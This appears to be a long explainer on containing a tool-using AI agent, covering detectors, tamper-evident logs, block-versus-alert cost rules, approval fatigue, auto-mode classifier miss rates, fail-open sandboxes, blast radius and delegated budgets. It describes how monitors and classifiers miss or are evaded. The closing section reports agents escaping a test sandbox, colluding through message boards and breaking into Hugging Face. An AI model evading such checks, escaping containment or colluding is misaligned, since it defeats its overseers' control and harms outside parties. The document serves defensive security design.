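Some detectors learn incidental features of their dataset instead of signs of an attack. When Zavrak used only tool names, response lengths and a code for each call's arguments, AUROC fell from 0.898 with the same tasks in training and testing to 0.640 with new tasks. Abbasi and colleagues trained several detectors on AgentDrift, a set of synthetic agent runs, and found that none did better than chance on AgentDojo. A text-based detector was almost perfect when trained and tested on either benchmark alone, partly because of incidental differences in the text. In AgentDrift's training data, "2026" appeared in 74% of benign runs but fewer than 5% of attacked ones.

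New tools can also cause false positives. As Abbasi and colleagues hid more tool names from their detectors, the sequence network's false-positive rate rose from 4.5% to 74%. Hiding some names at random during training kept the rate between 5% and 7%, but the network still became worse at ranking runs.

The invoice assistant is an easier case than these benchmarks because it has three fixed tools and does the same job every day. The company could train a detector on the assistant's own records, test it on a later month, and repeat the test whenever a tool changes. But it would have few real attacks to test with, so its estimate of the detection rate would remain uncertain.

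Zavrak's method analyses a session after it ends, which is soon enough to stop a draft that an accountant has yet to release but too late to stop an email sent during the session. *TrajAD* (2026) instead checks the run at intervals and, if it finds an anomaly, halts the run before the next step.

### Attackers who imitate normal behaviour

An attacker who knows what normal behaviour looks like can try to stay close to it. Only one of the 11 evaluations in Abbasi and colleagues' audit tested attackers who adapt to the detector. In their own study, changing one feature of the text that an attacker controls cut one detector's detection rate from 77% to 3%. They measured only the detectors' scores and did not check whether the altered attacks would still succeed.

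Having to imitate normal behaviour limits what an attacker can do. A fraudulent draft to a known supplier would have to resemble that supplier's usual invoices in amount, timing and frequency to avoid attention. Pattern detection may therefore reduce the sums an attacker can take even when it does not catch the attack. It offers little protection if one ordinary-looking action is enough to cause serious harm.

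### What a usable record contains

Both kinds of detection depend on a record of what happened. The enforcement point could store the refused draft to an unfamiliar account as follows:

| Field | Example | Why it is useful |
|---|---|---|
| Time | 7 October 2026, 09:14:03, from the enforcement point's clock | Puts events in order |
| Component | Invoice assistant, payment writer | Identifies the source of the request |
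| Profile version | 14 | Shows which rules applied at the time |
| Artefact hash | The hash of the model file in use | Reveals whether the model has changed |
| Requested action and arguments | Create draft, supplier 207, €9,200, account ending 0193 | Allows someone to check the decision |
| Decision | Refuse | Separates attempts from permitted actions |
| Rule applied | Account must match the supplier's record | Explains the refusal |
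| Result | No draft created | Shows what actually changed |

The record needs separate fields for the decision and the result because a permitted action can still fail. *From Agent Output to Authorized Transition* (Koch, 2026) distinguishes between an action that is allowed to run, one that has run, one with a known outcome and one with an acceptable outcome. If the payment system does not respond in time, the record should show the result as unknown until someone checks.

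The company should record these facts outside the component. Li and colleagues showed that an agent program can alter its own transcript. A model's explanation of its actions is also model output, so it may be mistaken or repeat a story from the hostile invoice. Agent-Sentry has this problem because it requires the agent to report where each argument came from, and Sequeira and Iqbal do not fully trust those reports.

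No single outside record covers everything. The enforcement point can confirm that it forwarded a request, but only the payment system can confirm that a draft exists. Koch proposes using each source as evidence only for facts it can establish. Even a genuine record of a successful tool call does not show that the payment was correct.

### What a hash chain proves

Logs in ordinary files are easy to edit. A hash chain makes later changes visible by linking each entry to the previous one. A hash function *H* turns any data into a short code, and in practice nobody can find different data with the same code. If *e*ᵢ is entry number *i* and ‖ means joining two pieces of data, the chain is

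hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁ ‖ eᵢ)

If someone changes the amount in entry 3 from €9,200 to €4,200, the third hash no longer matches. Recomputing it would make the fourth hash wrong, and so on to the end of the log. Deleting or reordering earlier entries breaks the chain in the same way.

Someone who controls the whole log could still alter an entry and recalculate every later hash. The company should therefore regularly copy the latest hash to a separate system that the log's administrator cannot change. If the chain matches the copied hash, this proves that nobody has altered the entries up to that copy. Entries added since then are less protected, because an intruder could remove them and leave a valid, shorter chain.

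A hash chain cannot reveal an event that never entered the log. If the agent bypasses the enforcement point and reaches the payment system another way, the chain will still verify, but the log will lack the payment draft. Comparing the log with the payment system's list of drafts can expose the gap. If the list has 212 drafts and the log has 211, someone needs to investigate. The chain also does not show that an entry was true when the enforcement point wrote it.

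### CAVA and OpenTelemetry

An agent can perform the same action in different ways, such as publishing code through a typed command, a tool call or a web browser. If the log records these as unrelated events, the measured rates and sequences of actions become unreliable. An approval tied to the text of one command may also fail to match an equivalent command.

Wang (2026), in *CAVA*, proposes translating each event into a standard record, or canonical action. Its fields include the program or tool, the operation, the systems it affects, the target and whether the action is reversible. CAVA then calculates a fingerprint of the canonical action *C*(*a*):

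F(a) = H(canon(C(a)))

Here "canon" means writing the chosen fields in a fixed order and format. Approvals and receipts refer to the fingerprint, so they apply to the action's meaning rather than its original wording. Wang's reference list has no separate field for an amount, so the company would need to add one for payments. Otherwise, drafts for €4,200 and €9,200 could share a fingerprint.

Wang expanded 96 scenarios into 384 variants, and CAVA scored 100% on all nine measures. Some measures had few cases (only 12 variants tested whether equivalent actions matched), and the baselines were deliberately simple methods, such as comparing raw text. Wang works for a company and describes a commercial product built on CAVA, whose full translation rules are not public. Wang presents the scores as a check on the paper's own examples, not as evidence that CAVA would work for every company.

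OpenTelemetry is a widely used open standard for recording what software does. Its conventions for generative AI give common names to details such as the model, the operation, the tool and the number of tokens processed, so one monitoring system can read records from different agents. This helps with rate thresholds and output comparisons. But the agent program itself often produces these records, and operators may keep only a sample to save money, so they are useful alongside the enforcement point's log but can't reliably replace it.

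### Privacy and legal duties

A detailed log can contain suppliers' bank details, employees' names and anything else in a prompt. Leaving this content out protects privacy but makes detection harder. In one comparison, Zavrak's neural detector had an AUROC of 0.917 with the arguments and responses and 0.640 without them. OpenTelemetry's conventions leave out prompts, outputs and tool arguments by default, so a company that needs them has to choose to collect them.

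Qi and colleagues recommend redaction and limits on personal information in logs. The company could keep the standard fields for a long time and the full prompts for only a few weeks, in a separate store that few people can open. Replacing an account number with an ordinary hash doesn't hide it from someone with a list of suppliers' accounts, who can hash each one and look for a match. A keyed hash, which also requires a secret, prevents this as long as the secret stays out of the log.

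The EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. These records must help people identify risks and substantial changes, and monitor the system in use. Providers and deployers must keep the logs they control for a period suited to the system's purpose, with a minimum of six months unless other law provides otherwise. The Act specifies minimum log contents only for certain remote biometric identification systems and does not require a hash chain.

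These duties do not yet apply. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amending law, in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the high-risk rules. They now start on 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in the Act, such as recruitment and credit scoring, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by EU safety law. An assistant that only reads invoices and drafts payments would probably not count as high-risk, but one that screens job applicants generally would.

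## Blocking versus alerting

Detecting the unusual €9,200 draft does not stop it, so the company has to decide in advance whether the enforcement point should refuse a flagged action or let it proceed and alert someone. Blocking will sometimes stop legitimate work, while alerting lets a hostile action continue until someone responds.

### A rule for choosing

Let *p* be the probability that a flagged action is hostile. For a typical flagged action this is the detector's precision, which can be as low as 1% when attacks are rare. The choice also depends on four other quantities:

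- *C* is the cost of wrongly stopping legitimate work.
- *a* is the cost of handling an alert.
- *L* is the loss from a hostile action that nobody stops.
- *d* is the share of *L* that the company loses before responders act.

Assume for now that a block is complete and needs no handling. Blocking then costs *C* if the action was legitimate and nothing if it was hostile, so its expected cost is (1 − *p*)*C*. An alert costs *a* in either case, and a hostile action adds a loss of *dL*, so the expected cost of alerting is *a* + *pdL*. Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, gives the general principle, which is to choose the option with the lowest expected cost. The company should therefore block when

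(1 − p)C < a + pdL

or, after rearranging,

p > (C − a) / (C + dL)

Suppose the flagged action is a payment. Wrongly stopping a real one costs €50 in staff time, and handling an alert costs €5. A fraudulent one would cost €10,000, half of it before anyone responds. The threshold is

(50 − 5) / (50 + 0.5 × 10,000) ≈ 0.9%

At a precision of 1%, blocking is slightly cheaper than alerting, even though 99 of every 100 blocked payments are legitimate. Blocking 100 flagged payments costs 99 × €50, or €4,950. Alerting on them costs €500 in handling plus €5,000 in fraud, or €5,500.

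The answer is very different if the assistant downloads a library it does not need. If the worst outcome costs €100 in cleanup, and responders act after a tenth of the damage is done, the threshold is 45/60, or 75%. The company should then alert rather than block unless it is more than 75% sure that the download is hostile.

### Actions that nobody can undo

The share *d* depends mostly on whether anyone can reverse the action. An accountant can reject a draft payment at no loss, so *d* is close to 0. Once an email containing bank details has left the company, *d* is 1. *C* is €50 and *a* is €5 throughout the table.

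| Share lost before responders act | Threshold if L = €10,000 | Threshold if L = €100 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 90% |
| 0.1 | 4.3% | 75% |
| 0.5 | 0.9% | 45% |
| 1 | 0.4% | 30% |

Even a large potential loss does not justify blocking on weak evidence if responders can prevent all the damage after an alert. When they can prevent none of it, the company only learns from the alert what it has lost, so it makes sense to block a €10,000 action even if it is almost certainly legitimate.

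The company can also lower *d* by making actions reversible. For example, keeping deleted files for 30 days would make an alert about a deletion much more useful. Qi and colleagues include rollback hooks, which undo actions, among an agent's runtime safeguards.

### Where the rule can give a bad answer

The company rarely knows *p* well, because it has few real attacks to learn from. An error near the threshold does little harm, since both options cost about the same there. A larger error can be expensive, especially if the company underestimates *p*. In the payment example, alerting when *p* is really 5% costs about €208 more per flagged action than blocking, while blocking when *p* is really 0.1% costs only €40 more than alerting.

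Expected cost can also hide a small chance of a disastrous loss. *When Is a Memory Safe Enough to Act On?* (2026) proposes an additional test for agents that act on stored information. The agent may proceed only if the expected loss exceeds neither the cost of abstaining nor a fixed limit *δ*, and the probability of a loss above *δ* is under a cap. The agent should make another check if the check could change the decision and its expected benefit exceeds its cost.

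Attackers may also want the company to block requests. *LLM Safeguard is a Double-Edged Sword* (2024) demonstrated attacks that make a safeguard reject legitimate requests, so that users lose the service. *A Survey of Attacks on Large Language Models* (2025) lists such attacks as a form of denial of service.

The invoice assistant is exposed to such attacks because anyone can send it an invoice. If one suspicious invoice stopped the whole assistant, a false alarm might cost €5,000 in delayed payments instead of €50, and the threshold would rise from 0.9% to about 50%. The company should therefore refuse the suspicious invoice and let the assistant continue with the others.

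The assumption that a block needs no handling matters less. If every block also costs €5 to investigate, the payment threshold rises only from 0.9% to 1.0%. Whether the block is complete matters more, because an agent may reach the same result another way, as Gemini CLI's agent did through its command line.

### Responses between blocking and alerting

| Response | In the invoice assistant | What it may fail to stop |
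|---|---|---|
| Delay | Hold a flagged draft for two hours | Harm that nobody looks into during the delay |
| Ask a person | Have an accountant confirm the amount | A request that the accountant approves out of habit |
| Reduce to read-only | Let the assistant read invoices but not draft payments | Leaks of what it reads |
| Throttle | Allow 3 drafts an hour instead of 30 | One large fraudulent payment |
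| Quarantine | Cut the assistant off from the network and keep its files for investigators | Harm already done |
| Revoke credentials | Cancel the key with which the payment writer logs in | Misuse of any other key |

Delay and throttling work by reducing *d*. If responders need an hour, the throttle in the table cuts the number of fraudulent drafts in that time by up to 90%. The company can use either response without being sure that an attack is under way, because a mistake only delays legitimate work. Quarantine and revocation stop much more legitimate work, so the company needs stronger evidence or a larger possible loss to justify them.

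Revoking a component's access is less disruptive when the component has its own credential. In Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work, each session has a limited token that can be cancelled without affecting the user's own login, according to Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products*. Cowork also offers a setting between read-only and full access, in which the agent can change files in a folder but not delete them.

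A company can choose a response for each type of action before anything goes wrong. In a beta feature, GitLab, a software development platform, lets its agents read by default but asks a person before they write or delete. This rule is easy to understand, but it treats every read as harmless, even one that covers all the suppliers' bank details.

NVIDIA's *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk* suggests a more detailed scheme for coding agents:

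1. The organisation denies access to critical files, and no user can approve an exception.
2. The agent may read and write freely in its own workspace, except for configuration files.
3. The organisation permits specific operations outside the workspace that the work needs.
4. Everything else needs a person's approval each time.

The guidance rejects "allow once, run many" approvals for actions that would break the agent's isolation because one harmless network connection, for example, is little evidence that the next will be harmless.

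Retries after a refusal also need a limit. In *OSGuard* (2026), a benchmark for agents that operate computers, a guard returns its objection to the agent, which proposes a different action. The run ends if the guard approves nothing within a fixed number of attempts. Retrying lets the agent recover from a false alarm, but it also gives a compromised agent several chances to find an action the guard will accept.

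### How carefully people approve requests

Asking a person to approve an action helps only if that person reads the request. NVIDIA warns that developers who have to approve an agent's actions repeatedly may start approving risky ones without reviewing them. *SAFETY SENTRY* (2026) similarly criticises guards that label every action either safe or unsafe, because all uncertain cases then go to the user. Its own guard can execute an action, ask the user about it or refuse it, so it refuses clear violations without asking.

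Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, originally asked for approval before it ran a command or changed a file. According to Anthropic, approval fatigue appeared within weeks, and users approved roughly 93% of requests. The company's newer post, *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), puts the figure at 97%.

A 97% approval rate could still reflect careful review, because a perfect reviewer would approve 97% of requests if 97% were harmless. Anthropic therefore tested users' attention more directly, with 1,053 paid participants. Partway through each coding session, the researchers replaced the text of one request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 participants (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session, but only about 5% when it came after 50 or more requests.

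The testers worked in a test environment, not on their own projects, so they had less to lose than a developer at work. They also knew someone was evaluating them, though not what for, which might have made them more careful. The exact rate may not apply in an accounts department, but it is low enough to suggest that routine approval is weak protection.

Suppose the company holds each flagged payment until an accountant decides, and the review costs €5 and the delay €2. If *p* is 1% and the accountant never makes a mistake, this costs €7 per flagged payment, compared with €49.50 for blocking and €55 for alerting. But an accountant who approves every legitimate payment and catches only 13.6% of the fraudulent ones would let through an average of €86.40 in fraud per flagged payment, bringing the total to €93.40. Review is cheaper than blocking only if the accountant catches more than about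 58% of the fraudulent payments.

Asking a human reviewer to check fewer actions may increase the share of dangerous ones caught. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) models a guard that gives each action a risk score and sends the action to the reviewer if the score reaches a threshold. A lower threshold sends the reviewer more dangerous actions, but it also adds to the reviewer's load and makes each decision less reliable. The best threshold therefore depends on how many requests the reviewer has already seen.

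A sandbox can remove the need for many permission requests. When Anthropic let Claude Code work freely inside a sandbox that limited file changes and denied network access by default, permission requests fell by 84%. People may also pay more attention to larger decisions. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans it proposes, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. Users probably reject some plans over taste rather than safety, but the higher rate suggests that they read the plans.

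The accountant who reviews the invoice assistant's drafts is in the same position as these users, since every draft needs a decision. The company could show the invoice total next to the drafted amount and highlight any difference. It could also occasionally insert false drafts, which the payment system would never pay, to measure how many the accountant catches.

### Replacing the approver with a classifier

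Claude Code's auto mode uses a classifier, itself a language model, to make most of these decisions. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the order of checks:

1. Actions that only read, such as searching files, go ahead without a classifier check, as do actions that match the user's own narrow permission rules.
2. Changes to files inside the project also go ahead, because developers can review and undo them later.
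3. For everything else, a fast first stage answers yes or no and leans towards blocking.
4. If the first stage flags the action, a slower second stage reasons about it before deciding.

The classifier reads the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations, which might persuade it to allow something dangerous. It also does not read tool results, where hostile instructions may be hiding. Anthropic measured the errors after each stage:

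| Test | First stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless actions blocked, from 10,000 real tool calls | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Dangerous actions missed, from 52 real cases in which the agent exceeded its instructions | 6.6% | 17% |
| Data thefts missed, from 1,000 synthetic attempts | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second stage removes most false alarms but lets more dangerous actions through. With the payment costs used earlier, it would prevent about 810 false blocks per 10,000 actions, saving €40,500. Each dangerous action would be 10.4 percentage points more likely to get through, which adds an expected cost of €1,040 per dangerous action. The second stage would therefore be worth using unless more than about 39 of the 10,000 actions were dangerous.

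The 17% is a rough estimate because it comes from only 52 cases, which gives a 95% confidence interval of about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier correctly identified the danger but wrongly classified the user as having agreed to the action. A request to "clean up" proposed code changes, for instance, does not give permission to overwrite the project's history.

In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) tested auto mode on tasks that were deliberately vague about what the agent could touch or how much risk was acceptable. Auto mode missed 81.0% of the dangerous actions. More than a third of the actions that changed something were file edits inside the project, which the classifier never checked. Agents sometimes made these edits to get the effect of an unavailable command.

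Even among the 160 actions that the classifier checked, it missed 70.3% of the dangerous ones and blocked 31.9% of the others. Ji and colleagues attribute the difference from Anthropic's figures to the harder tasks and do not see a contradiction. But their result shows that a company cannot assume a 17% miss rate for its own work, especially if its staff give vague instructions.

Anthropic has since strengthened the classifier. In the study with 1,053 testers, it blocked 89% of the dangerous commands. After changes prompted by Apollo Research, an outside testing firm, its miss rate on synthetic attacks fell from 12% to 7%. Neither test repeats the one by Ji and colleagues, so it is unclear how much auto mode has improved on vague tasks.

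The August post also reports an outside test in which none of 720 prompt-injection attempts succeeded against any of three Claude models in auto mode. But only 0.09% succeeded against Anthropic's latest models without auto mode, so the test is stronger evidence about the models than about the classifier. Willison (2026), an independent developer, wrote that he wants more independent confirmation of these results. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems.

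A false block does little harm if the agent can continue. Auto mode gives the agent the reason for a refusal and instructs it to find a safer approach rather than work around the block. After three refusals in a row or 20 in a session, auto mode goes back to asking the user, or ends the run if no user is present. An invoice assistant that works overnight would need a similar rule, because nobody would be there to answer its questions.

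### Observe, warn, then enforce

A new profile almost certainly contains mistakes, so *p* is low for its first refusals. Many companies therefore use a profile to record violations before they use it to block anything.

AppArmor, the Linux security module, has two modes. According to Ubuntu's *AppArmor*, enforce mode blocks each violation of a profile, while complain mode permits and logs it. A tool can then read the log and suggest changes to the profile. Ubuntu supplies some experimental profiles in complain mode because they are not mature enough to enforce, so a loaded profile may not be blocking anything. In Ubuntu's example output, 24 of the 119 loaded profiles are in enforce mode.

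AppArmor's *aa-complain* (2026) notes that explicit "deny" rules still apply in complain mode. This is useful for actions too dangerous to allow during a trial, such as reading the payroll folder. But according to Ubuntu's guide, explicit denials leave no message in the log, so a mistaken one could break the program without an obvious cause.

Kubernetes, a system for running containers on many machines, separates warnings from silent records. It groups containers into pods and checks each new pod against one of three security levels. Kubernetes' *Pod Security Admission* defines these modes:

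| Mode | What happens to a pod that breaks the rules |
|---|---|
| Audit | Kubernetes creates it and adds a note to the audit log |
| Warn | Kubernetes creates it and warns the user |
| Enforce | Kubernetes rejects it |

An administrator can use a different level for each mode. A team might enforce the moderate "baseline" level while warning about anything that breaks the strict "restricted" level. Kubernetes' *Enforcing Pod Security Standards* recommends setting audit and warn to the level the team eventually wants to enforce. The team can then fix violations before the stricter level starts rejecting its pods. After that, the warnings can still show, for example, what a newer version of the rules would reject.

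For the invoice assistant, the company could start by logging violations of every entry in the profile but enforcing only the few that prevent irreversible harm. After a few weeks it could send warnings to the developer, and then enforce the remaining entries one at a time, starting with those that have produced no false alarms.

The trial has to be long enough to include rare work. If a legitimate action has a one-in-30 chance of occurring on any given day, a 30-day trial has about a 36% chance of missing it, and a 90-day trial has about a 5% chance. Someone also has to judge each logged violation before adding it to the profile, because an attack during the trial would otherwise become a permitted action.

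### When the containment itself fails

Even a tested profile offers no protection if its enforcement point does not start. The component may then keep running without containment (failing open) or stop (failing closed).

GitLab's agents run in automated jobs, and a sandbox limits which files and network addresses each job can reach. GitLab's *Remote execution environment sandbox* explains that the job fails open by default, so if the sandbox software is missing or lacks the privileges it needs, the job logs a warning and runs without protection. The network rules then have no effect, and the agent can contact any address its host machine can reach.

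This default lets jobs continue, but it amounts to alerting with a large *d*. A job may finish before anyone reads the warning, and an attacker who can make the sandbox fail can remove its protection. Administrators can now select "Don't run flows when the sandbox is unavailable", which makes the job fail instead. A project's configuration file cannot override this setting.

The setting checks that the sandbox command works inside the job, but a project that supplies its own software image controls which program that command runs. GitLab therefore says that the setting cannot guarantee isolation for such projects. It suggests a firewall on the host machine to limit what unprotected jobs can reach. This firewall would keep working if the sandbox failed.

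Failing closed also has drawbacks. An early version of Claude Cowork ran the entire agent inside a virtual machine, a simulated computer with its own operating system, and any failure during start-up made the product unusable. Anthropic moved the agent program out of the virtual machine but kept running the agent's code inside it, so the agent could still answer the user and help find the fault if the virtual machine failed.

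Kubernetes lets administrators choose, for each of their own admission policies, what happens when the check itself produces an error. "Fail" (the default) refuses the request, and "Ignore" lets it through. The invoice assistant could use both approaches. If its enforcement point cannot reach the supplier database to confirm an account number, the assistant could continue to read invoices, but the enforcement point should refuse new drafts until the database is back.

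## Limiting the blast radius

If the enforcement point lets a hostile action through, or an attacker takes over one of the assistant's tool servers, the damage depends on what the compromised part can reach. The company can work out that reach in advance, without knowing which attack will succeed.

### Calculating reach

A component's blast radius is everything it can read, change or reach before someone stops it. The permissions in its profile are only the starting point, because an attacker may use the component to take over a service it contacts, and then use that service's permissions too. Let *G*(*x*) be everything that *x* may read, change or contact directly. The calculation starts from the component *c* and repeats one step:

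R₀ = G(c)

Rₙ₊₁ = Rₙ together with G(s), for every service s in Rₙ that an attacker could take over

It ends when a step adds nothing new.

The hard part is deciding which services an attacker could take over. A cautious company would count every service that processes requests from the component, unless it has a specific reason to trust that service. A list of known flaws is not enough to rule a service out, because the attacker may have found one that nobody has published.

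Two versions of the invoice assistant's package mirror show how much this can matter. In the first, the mirror fetches libraries from the internet on request and can connect to any address. The company's 40 developers also install their software from it. In the second, the assistant has its own mirror, and a firewall outside the mirror blocks all its outgoing connections. A separate machine, which the assistant cannot contact, downloads the approved libraries and copies them to the mirror.

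| Step | Mirror with internet access | Restricted mirror |
|---|---|---|
| Direct permissions | Invoice folder, supplier lookups, draft payments, temporary files, approved libraries | The same |
| Take over the mirror | Every internet address, and every library on the mirror | The assistant's own copies of the approved libraries |
| Alter the libraries | The 40 developers' computers, which install them | Nothing more |
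| Take over those computers | Source code, and every system the developers can log in to | Nothing more |

The assistant's profile is the same in both versions and lists no outside address. With the first mirror, a compromised assistant could still send invoices anywhere.

The company could instead let the mirror contact only one public library registry. This blocks the mirror's access to most of the internet, but some data could still leave in its requests, because the registry belongs to an outside organisation that receives them.

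The table assumes that an attacker can take over only the mirror. The company should repeat the calculation for the supplier database and the payment system. For example, if the ordering department's software runs on the same server as the supplier database, an attacker who takes over the database may also be able to reach that software. The assistant needs both systems to work, so the company has to limit what an attacker could reach through them.

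### What each control removes

| Control | What it removes from the assistant's reach | What stays within reach |
|---|---|---|
| Separate user account | Other users' private files and programs | Files open to everyone, and the network |
| Container | The host's files, except the folders the company shares | The kernel, which the container shares with the host |
| Virtual machine | Direct use of the host's kernel | Services on the network |
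| Egress limits | Every address that is not on the list | Listed services, and whatever lies behind them |
| Short-lived credential for one task | Other suppliers' records, and any use after it expires | The current invoice's supplier |
| Secrets kept outside the component | The key itself | Requests that use the key while the component runs |
| Budgets | Actions beyond the limit | Actions up to the limit |
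| Separation between components | Other components' data and credentials | Anything the components share |
| Revocation, rollback and rebuild | Further access, and changes that someone can reverse | Copies of data that have already left |

The first three controls protect the host. All containers on a machine share its kernel, so a kernel flaw can expose the host and every other container. A virtual machine has its own kernel, so an attacker who takes control of that kernel must still get past the software that separates the virtual machine from the host. Researchers at the University of Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute have built a benchmark that measures how well language models can break out of containers.

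None of these three controls limits the network by itself. If the company moved the assistant from a container to a virtual machine but kept the first mirror, the assistant could still reach the whole internet. Egress limits prevent this if the company accounts for what the assistant can reach through each address on the list.

A credential's permissions and lifetime limit what a thief can do with it and for how long. Suppose the supplier query uses a key that can read all 2,000 supplier records and lasts 90 days. Anyone who copies the key can read every record until it expires, from any machine that can contact the database. If each invoice instead gets a new key that can read only one supplier's record and expires after ten minutes, a thief who copies it can read that one record for at most ten minutes.

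This works only if a service outside the assistant issues the credentials and limits how many it issues. Otherwise, a compromised assistant could request 2,000 credentials, one after another. The service could check that a new invoice has arrived before it issues each credential.

A company can also keep the key out of the assistant, as OWASP recommends. A small program outside the assistant adds the key to each request that the enforcement point has approved. A compromised assistant can still make requests while it runs, but it cannot copy the key for use elsewhere.

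Budgets limit the amount of damage but not its kind. The assistant's profile caps drafts at €150,000 a day, so it could create €450,000 of fraudulent drafts if nobody notices a problem for three days. A budget gives much less protection against leaks, because one request may be enough to send out a whole file.

Shared storage can easily break the separation between components. If two copies of the assistant can write to the same folder, they can pass data to each other, even if the company never meant them to communicate.

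When the company discovers a compromise, it should revoke credentials and cut the component off from the network before it repairs anything. It can then reverse the changes and rebuild the component from a clean copy, which is safer than trying to find everything an intruder left behind. But the rebuilt component has the same permissions as the old one, so its blast radius stays the same until someone changes those permissions.

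### Who can undo the isolation

Containment has to be tamper-proof, but the controls differ in who can switch them off.

| Who can remove it | Examples | When it fails |
|---|---|---|
| The component | A proxy address in an environment variable, or a rule in the agent's own settings file | As soon as hostile code runs |
| An operator | A container's shared folders, a firewall rule, or a virtual machine's network settings | When the attacker gets an operator's credentials or control of the host |
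| Normally no one while the process runs | A seccomp filter on system calls | When the attacker finds a kernel flaw, or gets a process without the filter to do the work |

A setting that the component can change prevents accidents but does not contain an attacker. A seccomp filter is much harder to remove, but the operator has to restart the process to correct a mistake in it.

A control can be permanent without being strict. A permanent seccomp filter that allows all network connections doesn't limit which addresses the assistant can reach, while a firewall rule that an operator could delete in a second might block the whole internet.

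An operator can change most of the controls a company uses, so their strength depends on how well the company protects the operator's credentials. If the reach calculation shows that the set *R* contains such a credential, or the machine that stores it, a compromised component could eventually undo the restrictions that the operator controls.

### How *Bounded Agents* limits delegated work

The calculation becomes more complicated when an agent gives part of its work to sub-agents, which may have sub-agents of their own. Muruaga (2026), in *Bounded Agents*, proposes a definition of blast radius for such chains. Each resource *r* has a damage score *b*(*r*) between 0 and 1. Each agent *p* has a set of permitted resources *R*(*p*), a damage budget *M*(*p*) and a running total *u*(*p*) of the budget already consumed. In slightly simplified notation, the agent's maximum blast radius is

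BR(p) = R(p) ∩ {r : b(r) ≤ M(p) − u(p)}

An agent can reach a resource only if it has permission and enough budget left. By default, the score gives a weight of 0.4 to how many people and systems the resource affects, 0.4 to how hard the damage is to reverse, and 0.2 to how sensitive the data is. In Muruaga's examples, a user's calendar entry scores 0.14 and sending an external email scores 0.78.

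When an agent delegates work, software outside the model gives the sub-agent only those resources that both its parent and its own role permit. Muruaga proves that a sub-agent's blast radius is never larger than its parent's:

1. The sub-agent's permitted resources are a subset of the parent's.
2. Its budget is no larger than the parent's.
3. Its consumed total is at least as large as the parent's.
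4. Its remaining budget is therefore no larger, so it can afford no resource that the parent cannot.

The third step assumes something about how the software tracks budget use, and the result does not hold without that assumption. Suppose the invoice folder scores 0.2, the supplier database 0.4 and the payment system 0.6. The assistant has used half of its budget of 1.0 when it starts a sub-agent whose role permits access to all three.

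| Agent | Budget | Consumed | Remaining | What it can reach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parent | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | Folder and database |
| Sub-agent that inherits the total | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.2 | Folder |
| Sub-agent that starts from zero | 0.7 | 0 | 0.7 | Folder, database and payment system |

If new sub-agents started from zero, a compromised agent could recover its spent budget by delegating. Muruaga explicitly requires that they not start from zero and notes that narrowing the permissions alone does not meet this requirement.

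The sub-agent's total has to rise whenever the parent's does, so copying the parent's total once, when the sub-agent starts, is not enough either. Suppose the parent had consumed only 0.1 at that point, which leaves the sub-agent 0.6. If the parent then uses the payment system, its remaining budget falls to 0.3, and the sub-agent can reach more than its parent.

The proof also compares agents along a single chain, so it does not limit what several sub-agents can do together. Two sub-agents with budgets of 0.6 each could use 1.2 between them, more than the original budget. One shared total for the whole task would fix both problems, but one compromised sub-agent could use it up and stop the others from working.

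The theorem also allows the blast radius to stay the same at every step. Muruaga's default cuts the budget by 30% each time an agent delegates, so an unused budget of 1.0 becomes 0.7, then 0.49, then 0.34. With the scores above, the first sub-agent can still reach everything, the second cannot reach the payment system, and the third cannot reach the payment system or the database.

A larger limitation is that the definition counts only permitted resources and omits what an attacker could reach by taking over a service. If the company scored the first package mirror 0.1 because downloads seem harmless, the result would leave out the internet and the developers' computers. The company should therefore score each service by everything an attacker could reach through it.

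When Muruaga tested the whole system on AgentDojo, successful data theft fell from 75–100% to zero in all four types of work. Muruaga inserted the attacker's tool call directly, so the result did not depend on whether the model resisted. But the drop came mainly from rules against combinations of actions, such as reading confidential data and then sending an external message. The evidence for the blast-radius result itself is the proof and 99 delegation scenarios, all of which came out as Muruaga expected.

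The system also lowered agents' task completion rate by 8.6 percentage points when a simulated person could approve high-impact actions, and by 13.9 points without approvals. On another benchmark, InjecAgent, 60.4% of attacks meant to cause direct harm still succeeded because each needed only one permitted action.

The rules on combinations apply only within one session. When Muruaga split an attack so that one session read the data and another sent it, the system allowed the attack. The paper acknowledges this limitation. Agents that can pass information between sessions could exploit it.

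### The OpenAI and Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, the public hub for AI models. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the agents were taking ExploitGym, which tests whether models can find ways to exploit software flaws. An unreleased research model drove most of the activity, and GPT-5.6 Sol also took part.

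The test sandboxes had no direct internet access, but agents could install software from a package service that OpenAI ran internally, which could download packages from the internet. The agents exploited previously unknown flaws in the service to make it send requests for them. Containment therefore failed at a permitted service that, like the invoice assistant's first mirror, had wider network access than the sandboxes it served.

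Separation between the agents failed too. They were supposed to work alone, but they all used the same package service and found ways to leave messages there. According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents could set up the first message board without exploiting a software flaw, because OpenAI had given them a shared credential that let them write files.

Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, estimate that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 joined the attack. They work for METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety research organisations. OpenAI did not pay them, but it gave them free use of its models and could redact non-public information from their report.

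| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 12 May | An agent left the first message on the package service |
| 26 May | Agents reached the internet through the service, and an OpenAI team noticed some of this activity around the same time |
| 27 June | An alert led staff to the message board, but they decided that the test did not need to stop |
| 4–6 July | The service failed under the agents' heavy use, and OpenAI found the compromise and rebuilt it |
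| 8 July | Agents reached the internet through the rebuilt service |
| 11–13 July | Agents compromised parts of Hugging Face's production systems |
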